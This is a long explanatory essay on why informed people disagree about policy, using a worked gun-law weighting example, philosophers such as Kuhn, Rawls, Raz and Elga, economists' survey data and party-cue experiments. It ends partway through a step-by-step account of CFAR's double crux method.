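Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay includes an example with invented figures, in which a gun control law would mean 500 fewer murders a year but leave 50 law-abiding owners unable to defend themselves. The speaker who gives the figures adds, "Overall I think that would be worth it". People could accept both figures and still disagree with that judgment, which a survey of evidence could not settle.

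Suppose each murder prevented counts as 1, and let *w* be the importance of one law-abiding owner being unable to defend themselves. Someone who simply adds up the gains and losses will support the law if

500 > 50 × *w*, which means *w* < 10.

Two people agree on both figures. One sets *w* at 2, weighs a gain of 500 against a loss of 100, and supports the law. The other sets *w* at 15, weighs the same gain against a loss of 750, and opposes it.

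A *w* above 10 has to rest on something other than the number of deaths, since some of the 50 would survive the attack and each of the others would be one death. The opponent may think, for example, that the state bears a responsibility for leaving an innocent person defenceless that it doesn't bear for a murder it failed to prevent, and that view does not depend on the 500 or the 50.

New facts could still bring these two people to vote the same way. If a better study found that the law would prevent 1,000 murders, the threshold would rise to 20, and the person at 15 would switch sides. If it found that the law would leave 500 owners defenceless, the threshold would fall to 1, and the person at 2 would switch. They would vote differently only when the ratio of murders prevented to owners left defenceless is between 2 and 15.

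Someone who treats self-defence as a limit reasons differently. Like Alexander's opponent of capital punishment, who says "I draw the line", this person holds that the state may not disarm a law-abiding citizen, whatever that would achieve. An infinite *w* doesn't quite capture this view, because it would still justify disarming 50 people if that somehow left 5,000 others better able to defend themselves. A believer in the limit would refuse, because the limit applies to what the state may do to a person, regardless of the overall result. The American philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

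Few people apply such a limit without exceptions. In a large country, even a one-day background check will occasionally leave someone without a gun when they need it. A person who accepts the check either gives access to guns a very large weight or believes in a limit with exceptions, in which case an opponent can ask what the exceptions are. Fogelin's abortion case is harder because the two sides disagree about who should be counted.

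### Weights in science

Scientists also have to weigh competing considerations. The American historian of science Thomas Kuhn had argued that proof cannot settle the choice between rival theories, and critics accused him of reducing science to mob psychology. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn (1977) replied that scientists share good criteria. A theory should be accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful in leading to new findings. But each criterion is imprecise, and they often conflict.

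In the eighteenth century, for example, chemists had to choose between the theory that burning uses up oxygen and the older theory that it releases a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction. Supporters of the phlogiston theory had hardly tried to do that, but their theory could explain why metals are much more alike than the ores they come from. Each theory was more accurate in one area, so chemists had to decide which area mattered more. Kuhn thought they could disagree about this without violating any of the shared criteria.

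The choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the Sun there, was similar. Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Johannes Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's was more consistent with the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and why water pumps work. Copernicus's was simpler only in that it explained the broad pattern of the planets' movements with one circle per planet instead of two. Calculating a planet's position with his system took no less work. Kuhn pointed out that if nobody had preferred Copernicus's system for other reasons, nobody would have made it more accurate.

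Kuhn thought that the shared criteria leave some room for choice. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* describes a more radical argument by the philosopher Samir Okasha, that the criteria cannot determine a choice at all. Okasha used the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can turn several voters' rankings into one group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, with the criteria in place of the voters. Suppose three theories rank X, Y, Z on accuracy, Y, Z, X on simplicity, and Z, X, Y on scope. X then beats Y on two of the three criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so counting criteria produces no winner. A scientist can escape the problem by judging *how much* more accurate or simple one theory is than another, and how much that matters, but this brings back the weights on which scientists differ.

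The philosopher John Norton objects to calling the criteria "values", as Kuhn does later in the essay. In notes for *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science*, a fall 2011 course at the University of Pittsburgh, he argues that the word makes the criteria seem freely chosen, when the best of them are justified because they lead to the truth. An inconsistent theory, for instance, can't be true. Norton adds that a cult could also have stable values and argue earnestly about them, so Kuhn's account leaves out what makes science successful. He concedes that simplicity is harder to justify, since the world isn't simple.

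Norton is right about accuracy and consistency, and his objection shows how the two kinds of weighing differ. A chemist who gave too much weight to the resemblance between metals could discover the mistake later, as the oxygen theory kept succeeding. But nothing that happens after the gun law passes could show that the right value of *w* was 2.

### Rawls's burdens of judgment

The American political philosopher John Rawls asked why reasonable, well-informed people who want to cooperate fairly still disagree so much. Selfishness, prejudice and ignorance explain a lot of disagreement, but he thought much would remain without them. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he called the remaining causes the *burdens of judgment* and listed six, without claiming the list was complete. The gun law can illustrate each one.

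1. The evidence is complex and conflicting, so it is hard to assess. Criminologists disagree about whether more guns mean more or less crime.
2. People may agree about which considerations are relevant and still give them different weights, as the people who set *w* at 2 and 15 do.
3. Concepts are vague and have hard cases, so people have to interpret them. Shooting a burglar who is already running away may or may not count as self-defence.
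4. A person's whole experience of life shapes how they assess evidence and weigh values, and no two people have had the same experience.
5. There are often different kinds of moral consideration on both sides, which makes an overall judgement difficult. One side here appeals to lives saved and the other to a right.
6. No set of institutions has room for every value, so people have to choose among things they cherish. A country can't keep guns scarce and also let every citizen have one within reach.

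The fourth burden is the closest to Alexander's idea that generators come from hundreds of past cases. Rawls thought that citizens of modern societies have such varied occupations, social groups and ethnic backgrounds that their experiences will lead them to judge many, if not most, complicated questions differently. A farmer who lives an hour from the nearest police station and a nurse who treats gunshot wounds in a city hospital will probably disagree about the gun law, even if neither is careless or selfish.

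But Rawls combined two kinds of influence in one item. The nurse's work may lead her to overestimate how many people are shot each year, which national figures can correct. It may also make her care more about the people who are shot, and no statistic can show whether she now cares too much or used to care too little. Hanson's demand that people justify the origins of their priors therefore applies much more clearly to the first effect than to the second.

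It is hard to measure how much experience matters. Javdani (2025), in *Engendering Pluralism in Economics*, surveyed 2,425 economists in 19 countries and found that women were significantly more likely than men to support positions that favour equity. Different experiences could explain this, but so could differences in which women and which men become economists. Critics of Rawls point out that his "burdens of judgment" affect disputes about justice as much as those about religion or how to live, though he hoped for more agreement about justice.

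### Goods with no exchange rate

Setting a value for *w* assumes that lives saved and self-defence can be measured on one scale. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher at Oxford, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that many goods can't be compared in this way. He called two options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they are not equally good.

The usual way to detect this is to improve one option slightly. Suppose someone can't choose between becoming a lawyer and a clarinettist. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter. Most people would still be torn, so the careers were not equal.

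The same test works on the gun law. Someone who is torn between preventing 500 murders and protecting 50 owners probably doesn't have a precise weight. If they had set *w* at exactly 10, a revised estimate of 510 murders should make the law clearly right, and it probably wouldn't. They may be sure that preventing 5,000 murders would justify the law and that preventing 20 would not, without being able to say where in between their answer changes.

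Raz also thought that refusing to make some comparisons is part of valuing certain things. Many people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their spouse for a month, though they might accept a better-paid job that kept them apart for as long. They think that someone who would sell companionship at any price has misunderstood what it is. Alexander's opponent of capital punishment may feel much the same about being asked how many murders an execution would have to prevent to be justified.

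The American philosopher Ruth Chang argued that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal. She asked whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the more creative. Neither seems more creative, and they don't seem exactly equal. She then imagined a very bad painter, clearly less creative than Mozart, who improves in tiny steps until he is as creative as Michelangelo. Chang argued that one tiny step can't turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. She said they are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

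If preventing 500 murders and protecting 50 owners are on a par, the supporter and the opponent may both be choosing reasonably, and neither has to think the other has made a mistake. Other philosophers, including John Broome, instead attribute these cases to vagueness in the word "better," which, like "bald," has no sharp boundary. On either view, no argument will produce an exact figure for *w*, but some figures can still be clearly wrong.

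### What divides economists

Economists are a good group for separating disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, because they can state their factual beliefs as numbers. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that disagreements over economic policy usually come from different predictions about what a policy will do. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) tested this claim in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*.

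In the summer of 1996 they sent questionnaires to specialists at the universities with the 40 leading American economics departments. Sixty-five labour economists replied (39% of those asked), as did 69 public economists (66%), who study taxation and government spending. The economists rated policy proposals in their own field from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favour". They also gave best estimates of relevant quantities, such as how many teenage jobs a higher minimum wage would destroy, and answered four questions about values, including how they would trade off efficiency against equality.

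At least three-quarters of the specialists took the same side on only one of the 13 proposals, a higher petrol tax. Their policy views were much more closely related to their values than to their estimates. The typical correlation between a value answer and a policy view was 0.53 among labour economists and 0.35 among public economists, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Between an estimate and a policy view it was 0.18 and 0.13 respectively, and it was hardly higher for estimates that ought to matter to the policy in question.

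The pattern varied by proposal. The table gives the share of the variation in economists' opinions that their values and relevant estimates could account for, separately and together.

| Proposal | Values alone | Estimates alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 51% | 2.5% | 51% |
| Raise the petrol tax | 21% | 0.5% | 23% |
| End affirmative action | 28% | 20% | 36% |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | 19% | 18% | 31% |
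| Pay for schools from state instead of local funds | 11% | 24% | 27% |

Economists who expected a higher minimum wage to destroy more jobs were hardly less likely to support it. On school funding, by contrast, their estimates of the effect on test scores mattered more than their values.

The survey probably understates the role of facts. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledged that economists may have interpreted the factual questions differently, which would weaken any measured link between their answers and their policy positions. They also asked about only a few quantities for each proposal, and much of the variation in policy positions remained unexplained. The correlation between values and policy positions may also exist partly because some economists adjusted their stated values to fit the policies they liked.

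Later surveys found a similar mixture. *Positive vs. Normative Economics*, which used surveys of economists and of the American public, found that largely the same factors predict people's factual beliefs about the economy and their value judgements, and that education is the strongest influence. So the two may be less separate than they look. *Mapping economists' belief spaces using survey data* (Van Gunten, 2023) found that the policy beliefs of economists line up ideologically even on issues where economists largely agree.

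The most detailed later work concerns the *social discount rate*, the annual percentage by which governments mark down future costs and benefits. The climate economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus arrived at long-term rates of 1.4% and 4.5%. Preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth about $250 today at Stern's rate and about $12 at Nordhaus's.

A common formula, the Ramsey Rule, separates the values from the facts:

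rate = δ + η × g

Here *g* is a forecast of growth in consumption per person, while δ and η are largely value judgements. δ is how much less people's welfare counts just because it comes later, and η is how much less an extra dollar matters to someone who is richer. Two economists who both expect growth of 2% will get a rate of 2% if they set δ at 0 and η at 1, and 5% if they set δ at 1% and η at 2.

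In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked over 200 experts for each of these numbers. Opinions varied particularly widely on δ, for which the most common answer was 0 and the average was 1.1%. The rates the experts recommended ran from 0 to 10%, but they agreed more about which rates were acceptable, with more than three-quarters including 2% in their range.

A similar survey of philosophers who work on discounting produced much the same figure. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, 91% of philosophers were comfortable with a 2% rate, compared with 77% of economists. Only 29 philosophers took part, and almost half of them didn't answer the question about the rate. The philosophers also had conflicting reasons. One thought that people alive now have a duty not to harm future generations, and suggested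 a very low rate. Another thought it acceptable, and sometimes required, to give more weight to people who are closer to us. By Stevenson's standard, people who accept the same rate for different reasons have no ethical dispute left about the rate.

### Whether reasons can change a weight

Philosophers have given two main replies to Stevenson's conclusion that reason cannot settle some value disputes. One is that people can reason about values by checking them against one another. A person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases and revises whichever seems less secure, until they fit together. Rawls called the goal of this process *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

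Suppose the opponent of the gun law, who sets *w* at 15, supports a law requiring owners to lock their guns away. It would prevent 100 accidental deaths a year and leave 20 owners unable to reach a gun in time. Anyone who sets *w* above 5 should oppose it. The opponent can lower *w*, give up the storage law, or explain why the cases differ, perhaps because many of the accidental deaths are of children. Each answer gives the two sides something to discuss. The supporter who sets *w* at 2 faces similar questions, such as whether to back a law that prevents 110 murders and leaves 50 people defenceless.

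The method removes inconsistencies, but two people who start with different convictions may both become consistent and still disagree. Philosophers who favour the method usually reply that a person should also consider rival moral theories and everything known about the world. That makes agreement more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

The other reply is that many apparent differences of value hide differences about facts. A common textbook example is a society whose members kill their parents before the parents grow frail, because they believe that everyone lives in the next world with the body they had at death. They may love their parents as much as anyone does, and disagree with outsiders only about the afterlife. The gun law can hide a factual dispute too. Someone may set *w* at 15 because they expect a disarmed population to lose its other freedoms, in which case the two sides haven't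 agreed on all the facts.

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that nobody has convincingly shown a fundamental moral disagreement between cultures, meaning one that would survive agreement on everything else. The philosopher Richard Brandt made one of the best attempts, studying the Hopi people of Arizona in the 1940s. He reported that Hopi children often handled captive birds so roughly that they died, and that adults saw little wrong with it. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, and didn't find one, so he concluded that the difference was one of basic attitude. Moody-Adams replied that an outsider can't easily rule out every such belief, or be sure what an act means to the people who do it. She also doubted that a culture has a single moral view, since its members argue among themselves.

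Her standard of proof is demanding, and if it prevents anyone from showing that two peoples agree on every relevant fact, it also prevents anyone from showing that such agreement would end their moral disagreement. Her objection about cultures also doesn't apply to Stevenson's smaller cases, such as the one about John and his mother, who live in the same house.

The survey by Fuchs and colleagues contains a rough test of the idea that hidden factual premises explain value disputes. They asked the economists whether they favoured more redistribution of income, then asked again on the assumption that it would do no economic harm. Average support rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale among labour economists and by 16 among public economists, so some had been less supportive because they expected harm. But the economists still disagreed about as much as before. The standard deviation,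 which measures how spread out their answers were, went from 23 to 26 among labour economists and from 21 to 19 among public economists.

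## Whether outlooks produce positions or group loyalty does

The economists' values correlated with their policy positions, but some of them may have adjusted their values to fit policies they already liked. The same doubt applies to generators. Alexander thought generators came first, and that many specific arguments were partly made-up justifications. If he was right, one underlying outlook explains why a person's views on unrelated subjects go together. An American who opposes gun control probably also wants lower taxes and stricter abortion laws, although nothing about guns settles what the tax rate should be. A deeper belief about people or government might connect the three. That person may instead have joined a party because their parents belonged to it, or because they cared about one of the issues, and then adopted the rest of its positions.

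### Two views of human nature

The American economist Thomas Sowell gave a well-known version of the outlook explanation in *A Conflict of Visions* (1987). He used "vision" to mean a person's sense of how the world works before any careful reasoning about it. People with the *constrained* vision think human sympathy and knowledge will always be limited, while people with the *unconstrained* vision think human beings could become much wiser and kinder, and that reason can find solutions to social problems.

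As a reviewer explained in The New York Review of Books, people with the constrained vision see war, poverty and crime as unavoidable results of human limits, and are more curious about how peace and prosperity come about. People with the unconstrained vision think war and poverty are what need explaining.

Each vision leads to a position on courts. People with the constrained vision doubt that anyone can foresee all the consequences of a ruling, so they want judges to apply the law as written. Econlib quotes Sowell's remark that they also see less of a gap between the moral and intellectual elite and everyone else, so they see little reason to let a judge's conscience override a statute. Someone who thinks a wise judge can see what justice requires will blame a judge who lets a bad law produce an unjust result.

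The constrained vision favours market prices because they combine scraps of knowledge from millions of people, none of whom has to be generous or well informed. Publishers Weekly's review of *A Conflict of Visions* lists market economies and constitutional law among the slowly evolved processes that people depend on in this vision. If capable officials can work out what people need, as the unconstrained vision assumes, they can also correct a market that pays advertisers more than nurses.

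Someone who thinks aggression is part of human nature will want weapons and alliances that deter attacks, while someone who thinks wars come from fear and misunderstanding will prefer negotiation and disarmament.

Sowell also argued that moral differences between the two sides come from their beliefs about causes and knowledge. If so, many apparent clashes of values come from different beliefs about what people are like, and evidence might change those beliefs.

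But each of these derivations needs an extra premise. Someone who doubts that officials know enough to run an economy could equally doubt that generals know enough to win a war, and oppose both. The economist Bryan Caplan's critical essay *Thomas Sowell's A Conflict of Visions* describes Sowell's thesis as the empirical claim that the two visions cover the overwhelming majority of people with political opinions. Caplan himself is an awkward case for that claim. Another economist, Arnold Kling, noted on Econlib that Caplan would favour open immigration and would not favour a strong national defence, while Sowell would take the opposite positions. Both men defend free markets. Kling added that Caplan's respect for educated opinion on free trade put him closer to the unconstrained vision, so people can apparently come to support free trade from either vision.

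### Measuring an outlook

Sowell relied mainly on the writings of political thinkers. Psychologists have tried to measure outlooks in ordinary people, and the best-known attempt is *moral foundations theory*, in which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others proposed that people have intuitive concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2009 Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek asked more than 1,500 online volunteers how relevant various considerations were to judging right and wrong, such as whether someone had suffered or had shown disrespect for authority. Liberals rated care and fairness well above the other three, and conservatives rated all five more evenly. This difference could explain why certain positions often go together. A person who gives weight to loyalty, authority and purity might want strict immigration rules, tough policing and limits on abortion for related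 reasons.

The questionnaire result has held up fairly well. In 2021 Kivikangas and colleagues combined 89 samples with more than 200,000 people and found the same general pattern, though its strength varied between populations. Davis and colleagues reported in 2016 that the link between conservatism and loyalty, authority and purity was weaker among Black Americans than among white Americans.

A different part of the 2009 paper has replicated much less well. Graham, Haidt and Nosek counted moral words in the sermons of liberal and conservative churches and found most of the differences they expected. In 2020 Jeremy Frimer repeated the analysis on new sermons and extended it to politicians, the media and organisations. Only 30% of the expected differences appeared, and on average they were 38 times smaller than in the original. The largest was a correlation of 0.14 between conservatism and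 words about purity.

Even a reliable correlation between moral concerns and ideology doesn't show which came first. Kevin Smith and colleagues (2017) studied people who had answered the questions more than once. Their moral foundations changed a good deal over time, and those changes did little to explain changes in their political attitudes. In 2019, Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Smith found that people's ideology predicted their later moral foundations, which suggests that people adjust their moral concerns to fit their politics. But if a questionnaire measures moral concerns less accurately than ideology, the concerns will look like a weaker cause than they are. The studies are evidence against the simple view that fixed moral intuitions produce political views, but they don't establish that political views produce moral intuitions in everyone.

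Jeremy Clifton, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, measures what he calls *primal world beliefs*, which are closer to Sowell's visions. These are very general beliefs about the world, such as whether it is abundant, just or dangerous. In Scientific American, Clifton described forty years of research in which conservatives, on average, saw the world as more dangerous than liberals did. That one belief seemed to account for conservative views on guns, borders, police and the military.

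Clifton and Nick Kerry used a more balanced set of questions than the older scale in nine samples totalling 5,461 people, mostly Americans, and the link between conservatism and seeing the world as dangerous almost disappeared. Their explanation, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Do conservatives believe in a dangerous world?* (2022), is that the older scale asked more about dangers that worry conservatives, such as the decline of society, than about dangers that worry liberals, such as injustice. In 2016, Bernie Sanders's supporters saw the world as more threatening than Donald Trump's supporters did, according to Penn Today's *Where political views and fundamental beliefs intersect*.

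Other world beliefs were more closely related to ideology. The belief that the world is hierarchical, meaning that people, places and things all have a rank, explained 20 times as much of the variation in ideology as the belief that the world is dangerous. Explained variation is the square of a correlation, so the correlation was about four and a half times as strong.

The finding about danger is a good reason to be careful with the new findings. For decades, a scale meant to measure an outlook was partly measuring political opinions, so it predicted them. Questions about respect for authority may have the same fault. One of the researchers, quoted in *Project debunks the idea that conservatives think the world is more dangerous* (2022), said "We debate policy; we never debate the underlying primal", and thought he would probably have different policy views if he had different primals. Surveys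 that ask people about their primals and policy views at the same time can't confirm this causal claim.

Some psychologists have looked for the source of political differences in how people think, and one long-standing view is that conservatives are more rigid. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), researchers who disagreed about this view jointly measured how far 6,181 Americans revised political beliefs after seeing evidence. Conservatives were more rigid by about 0.05 standard deviations, which means the average conservative was more rigid than about 52% of liberals. That difference is too small to explain much.

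### Positions that come in bundles

The rival explanation begins with evidence that most people have no outlook of the kind Sowell described. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that few Americans organised their political opinions around general ideas. In a 1956 survey, about 2.5% of people clearly relied on an idea such as liberalism or conservatism when they explained what they liked and disliked about the parties. Many more talked about benefits to groups such as farmers or workers, and over a fifth mentioned no issue at all. Converse also found that the average correlation between opinions on different domestic issues was 0.53 among candidates for Congress and 0.23 among the public. When interviewers asked the same people the same questions two and four years later, many answers on some issues changed back and forth as if people were guessing.

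Converse probably overstated how much people were guessing. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder showed that a person's views on a subject look much more stable when researchers average the answers to many questions about it. Some of what looked like guessing came from the questions, which were few and often clumsy.

If an outlook leads people to a whole package of views, it should do so in other countries too. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, tested this with surveys of 325,802 people in 99 nations between 1989 and 2014. They used three measures of cultural views (on sexual morality, immigration and women's role at work) and two of economic views (on social welfare and on private or state ownership of business), which gave six pairs of one cultural and one economic measure.

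For every pair of cultural and economic measures, the average correlation within nations was slightly negative, between −0.01 and −0.06. Depending on the pair, culturally right-wing people were significantly more likely to be economically right-wing in 7% to 21% of nations, and economically left-wing in 34% to 58%. People who want security may want both traditional rules and a state that protects their income. Combining right-wing cultural views with left-wing economic ones was especially common in formerly communist countries and among people with little interest in politics. In the United States, cultural and economic conservatism tend to go together, mainly among people who follow politics closely.

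These correlations are tiny, partly because a single question about state ownership is a crude measure of economic views. But a crude measure would only push correlations towards zero, and wouldn't make so many of them significantly negative. Human nature probably doesn't join low taxes to traditional morality, since the two don't go together in most of the world. According to Malka and colleagues, political scientists usually explain the link by saying that politicians package unrelated positions to attract a broad coalition, and that people who pay attention to politics learn the package.

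An outlook may shape only part of a person's politics. Malka and Soto (2015) proposed that a need for security and certainty draws people directly to cultural conservatism, while their economic views depend both on that need and on the political messages they hear.

Hyrum Lewis, a historian, and Verlan Lewis, a political scientist, go further in *The Myth of Left and Right* (2023). They argue that no single philosophy connects the positions of either side. In their account, people join a side because of their family, their friends or one issue they care about, adopt its other positions, and only afterwards learn a story that ties those positions together. Each side's positions also change over time. Most Republican politicians favoured free trade in the 1990s and many backed tariffs under Trump, and people called both positions right-wing.

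On this view, Sowell could derive a familiar set of positions from a view of human nature because a clever person can do this for almost any set. Someone who thinks people are incurably flawed could conclude that few should own guns and that no court should be able to execute anybody. That would be a coherent constrained vision with a different party's policies. The Lewises' argument is weaker for people whose positions don't match any large party's. American libertarians often side with Republicans on taxes and with Democrats on drug laws, and a general dislike of state power explains that combination better than loyalty to either party does. But libertarians have their own movement, which can also teach its members a set of positions.

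### Following the party

In *Party Over Policy*, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003) tested whether outlook or party had more influence on students' views of a proposed welfare programme. He chose 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong views on welfare and had them read what looked like a newspaper report on the proposal. One version of the programme was more generous than any real American one, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and two years of college fees. The other was harsher than any real one, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of 18 months. Half of the students read that 95% of House Democrats supported the programme, and half read that 95% of House Republicans did. They then rated it from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

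| Report | Liberals' rating | Conservatives' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Harsh, Democrats in favour | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Harsh, Republicans in favour | 2.6 | 4.9 |

Liberal students supported the harsh programme when Democrats did, and conservative students supported the lavish one when Republicans did. The students said that the details of the proposal and their own philosophy of government had shaped their opinion most, and that what the typical Democrat or Republican believes had shaped it least.

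In a second experiment, 54 liberal students each read about one programme. Those who learned nothing about either party's position preferred the generous programme, 4.8 to 3.3. The preference reversed, to 5.0 for the harsh programme and 3.2 for the generous one, when students learned that Democrats backed the harsh programme or that Republicans backed the generous one. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as the rest. Conservatives also followed their party in a third experiment, which showed them both programmes side by side. Those who knew the parties' positions reported reading just as carefully as those who didn't, and remembered just as many details.

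So the students did have outlooks, and these determined their choice until they learned what their party thought. Cohen's samples were small, and the students had never heard of these programmes. They may also have taken their party's support as evidence. A liberal who hears that nearly every Democrat in the House supports a harsh programme might reasonably suspect that it has merits the article left out. Such trust is itself a presumption built from past cases. But it doesn't explain why the students thought party positions had hardly influenced them but would influence others, especially their opponents.

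A party's supporters will usually agree with it under either explanation, so the useful evidence comes from cases where a party changes its position. Supporters should resist the change or leave the party if their outlooks produce their positions, and adopt the new position if group loyalty does.

Barber and Pope tested this in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* by telling some people about a liberal statement by Donald Trump and others about a conservative one. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, and many people supported whichever policy they heard he supported. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, the people most likely to follow him included those who knew less about politics, strong Republicans and self-identified conservatives. If conservatism were a philosophy that guided their opinions, self-identified conservatives should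 have been among the hardest to move to a liberal position.

Real reversals by parties have had similar effects. For *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) repeatedly surveyed the same Danes in 2010 and 2011. During that time, major parties unexpectedly proposed halving a widely used unemployment insurance programme and later abolishing a popular early retirement scheme. Support for the cuts rose about 15 percentage points more among those parties' voters than among similar people whose party hadn't changed its position. Some voters went from opposing the cuts to supporting them.

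In December 2020, Finland's centre-left government decided to end a benefit that supported laid-off older workers until retirement. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa (2025), in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, surveyed the same people before and after the decision. Support for ending the benefit rose by 17 to 22 points among voters of every governing party except the Left Alliance, where it rose by 6. On a four-point scale, government voters moved by 0.41 and opposition voters by 0.13. Voters' left-right positions made no significant difference, and neither did being old enough to need the benefit soon. With only two surveys, Nemčok and colleagues couldn't check whether the two groups were already moving apart, and some voters may have been persuaded by good arguments rather than by party loyalty.

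Group loyalty explains these cases well, but it fails to explain others. In 2014, the Norwegian government's proposal to ban street begging became a prominent controversy. *Do voters follow?* reports that party positions had a modest effect there, and that voters did not automatically shift when a party changed its position. In the United States, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* reports that people are harder to sway on issues they consider important, particularly when their party takes an unexpected side. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* cites research in which party positions had little effect on opinions about abortion.

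Information about a policy can also weaken a party's influence on its supporters. Researchers writing for LSE (2019), a London School of Economics blog site, found that Democrats would support whichever of sales or income taxes their party backed until they learned that sales taxes take a larger share of poor people's income. After that, the party influenced them less. In two large experiments, Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, also found that policy information weakened the party's influence, but getting people to think harder did not.

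*Policy basis of group sentiments* cites evidence that people's views on "culture war" issues can also change which party they identify with. People probably follow their party on pensions and tax design, where few started with a firm opinion, and are much more likely to choose a party that fits their views on an issue like abortion.

### Disputants who have done the reading

Most of this research is about ordinary voters or students reading about an unfamiliar policy. Alexander's generators concern people who have already been through the evidence, and who therefore have the kind of information that weakened party influence in the tax experiment. They may still have learned their positions from a group. Politically engaged people know best which views go together on their side, so a coherent set of opinions fits either explanation. Holding a view before one's party did, or keeping it after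 the party dropped it, is better evidence that the view comes from an outlook.

This matters for how much weight opponents should give one another. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga defended the *equal weight view* of disagreements with people we respect. Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race, each expecting the other to be as good a judge of the finish, and you name different winners. On this view, each of you should think the other equally likely to be right. If you were instead 70% confident in your own answer every time, you would expect to have been right in about 70 of 100 such disagreements. You would conclude that you were the better judge without having checked any of the results.

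The view takes the circumstances of a disagreement into account. If two friends split a modest dinner bill and one calculates a share of $28 while the other calculates $280, the first can reasonably trust the smaller figure, because people who get absurd answers have usually made a mistake.

The equal weight view seems to require people to suspend judgement on almost every political question, since most of us know intelligent, honest people who disagree with us. Elga denied this with the example of Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth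 to be as reliable on it as she is. The equal weight view therefore doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion equal weight, and Beth's disagreement could even make her more confident.

One objection is that this is circular, because Ann judges Beth less reliable using answers that Beth also disputes, and that Ann should instead treat the whole cluster of questions as one large disagreement. Elga replied that if Ann sets aside her views on the entire cluster, she has no definite opinion left about how reliable Beth is. She may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but her moral outlook affects whether she thinks that makes someone good at ethics. The equal weight view then implies nothing about the cluster, so it can't require her to suspend judgement.

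This reply defeats the demand that Ann give up her view, but it gives her no reason to be confident in it, since Beth can use the same argument. Elga's own horse race also makes Ann's position look weaker. Ann and Beth could have met before either had thought about these questions, considered each other equally reliable, and then taken the questions one at a time. After disagreeing about souls, each should have been at 50%, with no grounds for trusting the other less. The same would have happened with each later question. Ann can discount Beth now only because she settled the other questions before they compared answers. Elga could say that people with such different outlooks would never have begun as equals, but then the outlooks themselves need support.

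How much support Ann has depends partly on where her opinions came from. Suppose she is 80% sure of her answer to each of ten related questions, each with two possible answers. If she worked them out separately, the chance that she is wrong on more than half is about 0.6%, and Beth's ten opposite answers are strong evidence against Beth's judgement. If Ann took all ten from a party or church that she is 80% sure is right, there is a 20% chance that she is wrong on every one. Ten disagreements are then little more evidence against Beth's judgement than one would be. Cohen's students were sure that they had reasoned their way to their party's position, which suggests that Ann may not know how she reached her own opinions.

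Ann can still look for parts of the cluster that don't depend on either outlook. The age at which a foetus can feel pain is a scientific question, and Ann has a reason to trust Beth more if Beth has followed the evidence on it more carefully than she has.

Elga accepted that people who share most of their outlook but disagree about a few connected issues may have to revise their views substantially towards each other. A and B are in this situation, since they disagree about how often regulations succeed but agree on what success would be worth. Unless one of them can point to a better source of cases, Elga's argument gives neither of them a reason to keep their original view.

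## Experiments that brought opponents together to find what divides them

Opponents such as Ann and Beth will probably have an easier time finding questions that don't depend on either side's outlook if they look for them together. CFAR designed double crux for that purpose. In 2023, forecasting researchers organised a much larger search of this kind with people who disagreed about whether AI will destroy humanity.

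### Double crux, step by step

CFAR uses the example of two people who disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. The procedure has five steps.

1. The two people find a disagreement. They may hold opposite views, or one may be 60% sure of something and the other 90%.
2. They operationalize it by defining their terms and choosing a specific case. Whether this school should require uniforms next year is easier to discuss than whether uniforms are a good thing.
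3. Each lists their own cruxes, and they compare lists. The supporter might say that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. If the opponent thinks this is nonsense but would accept uniforms if it were true, they have a double crux.
4. Each imagines learning that they were wrong about the crux, and asks whether they would really change their mind. Someone who wants to answer "yes, but" has left out a reason.
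5. They repeat the process on the crux itself until they reach something they can look up or test.

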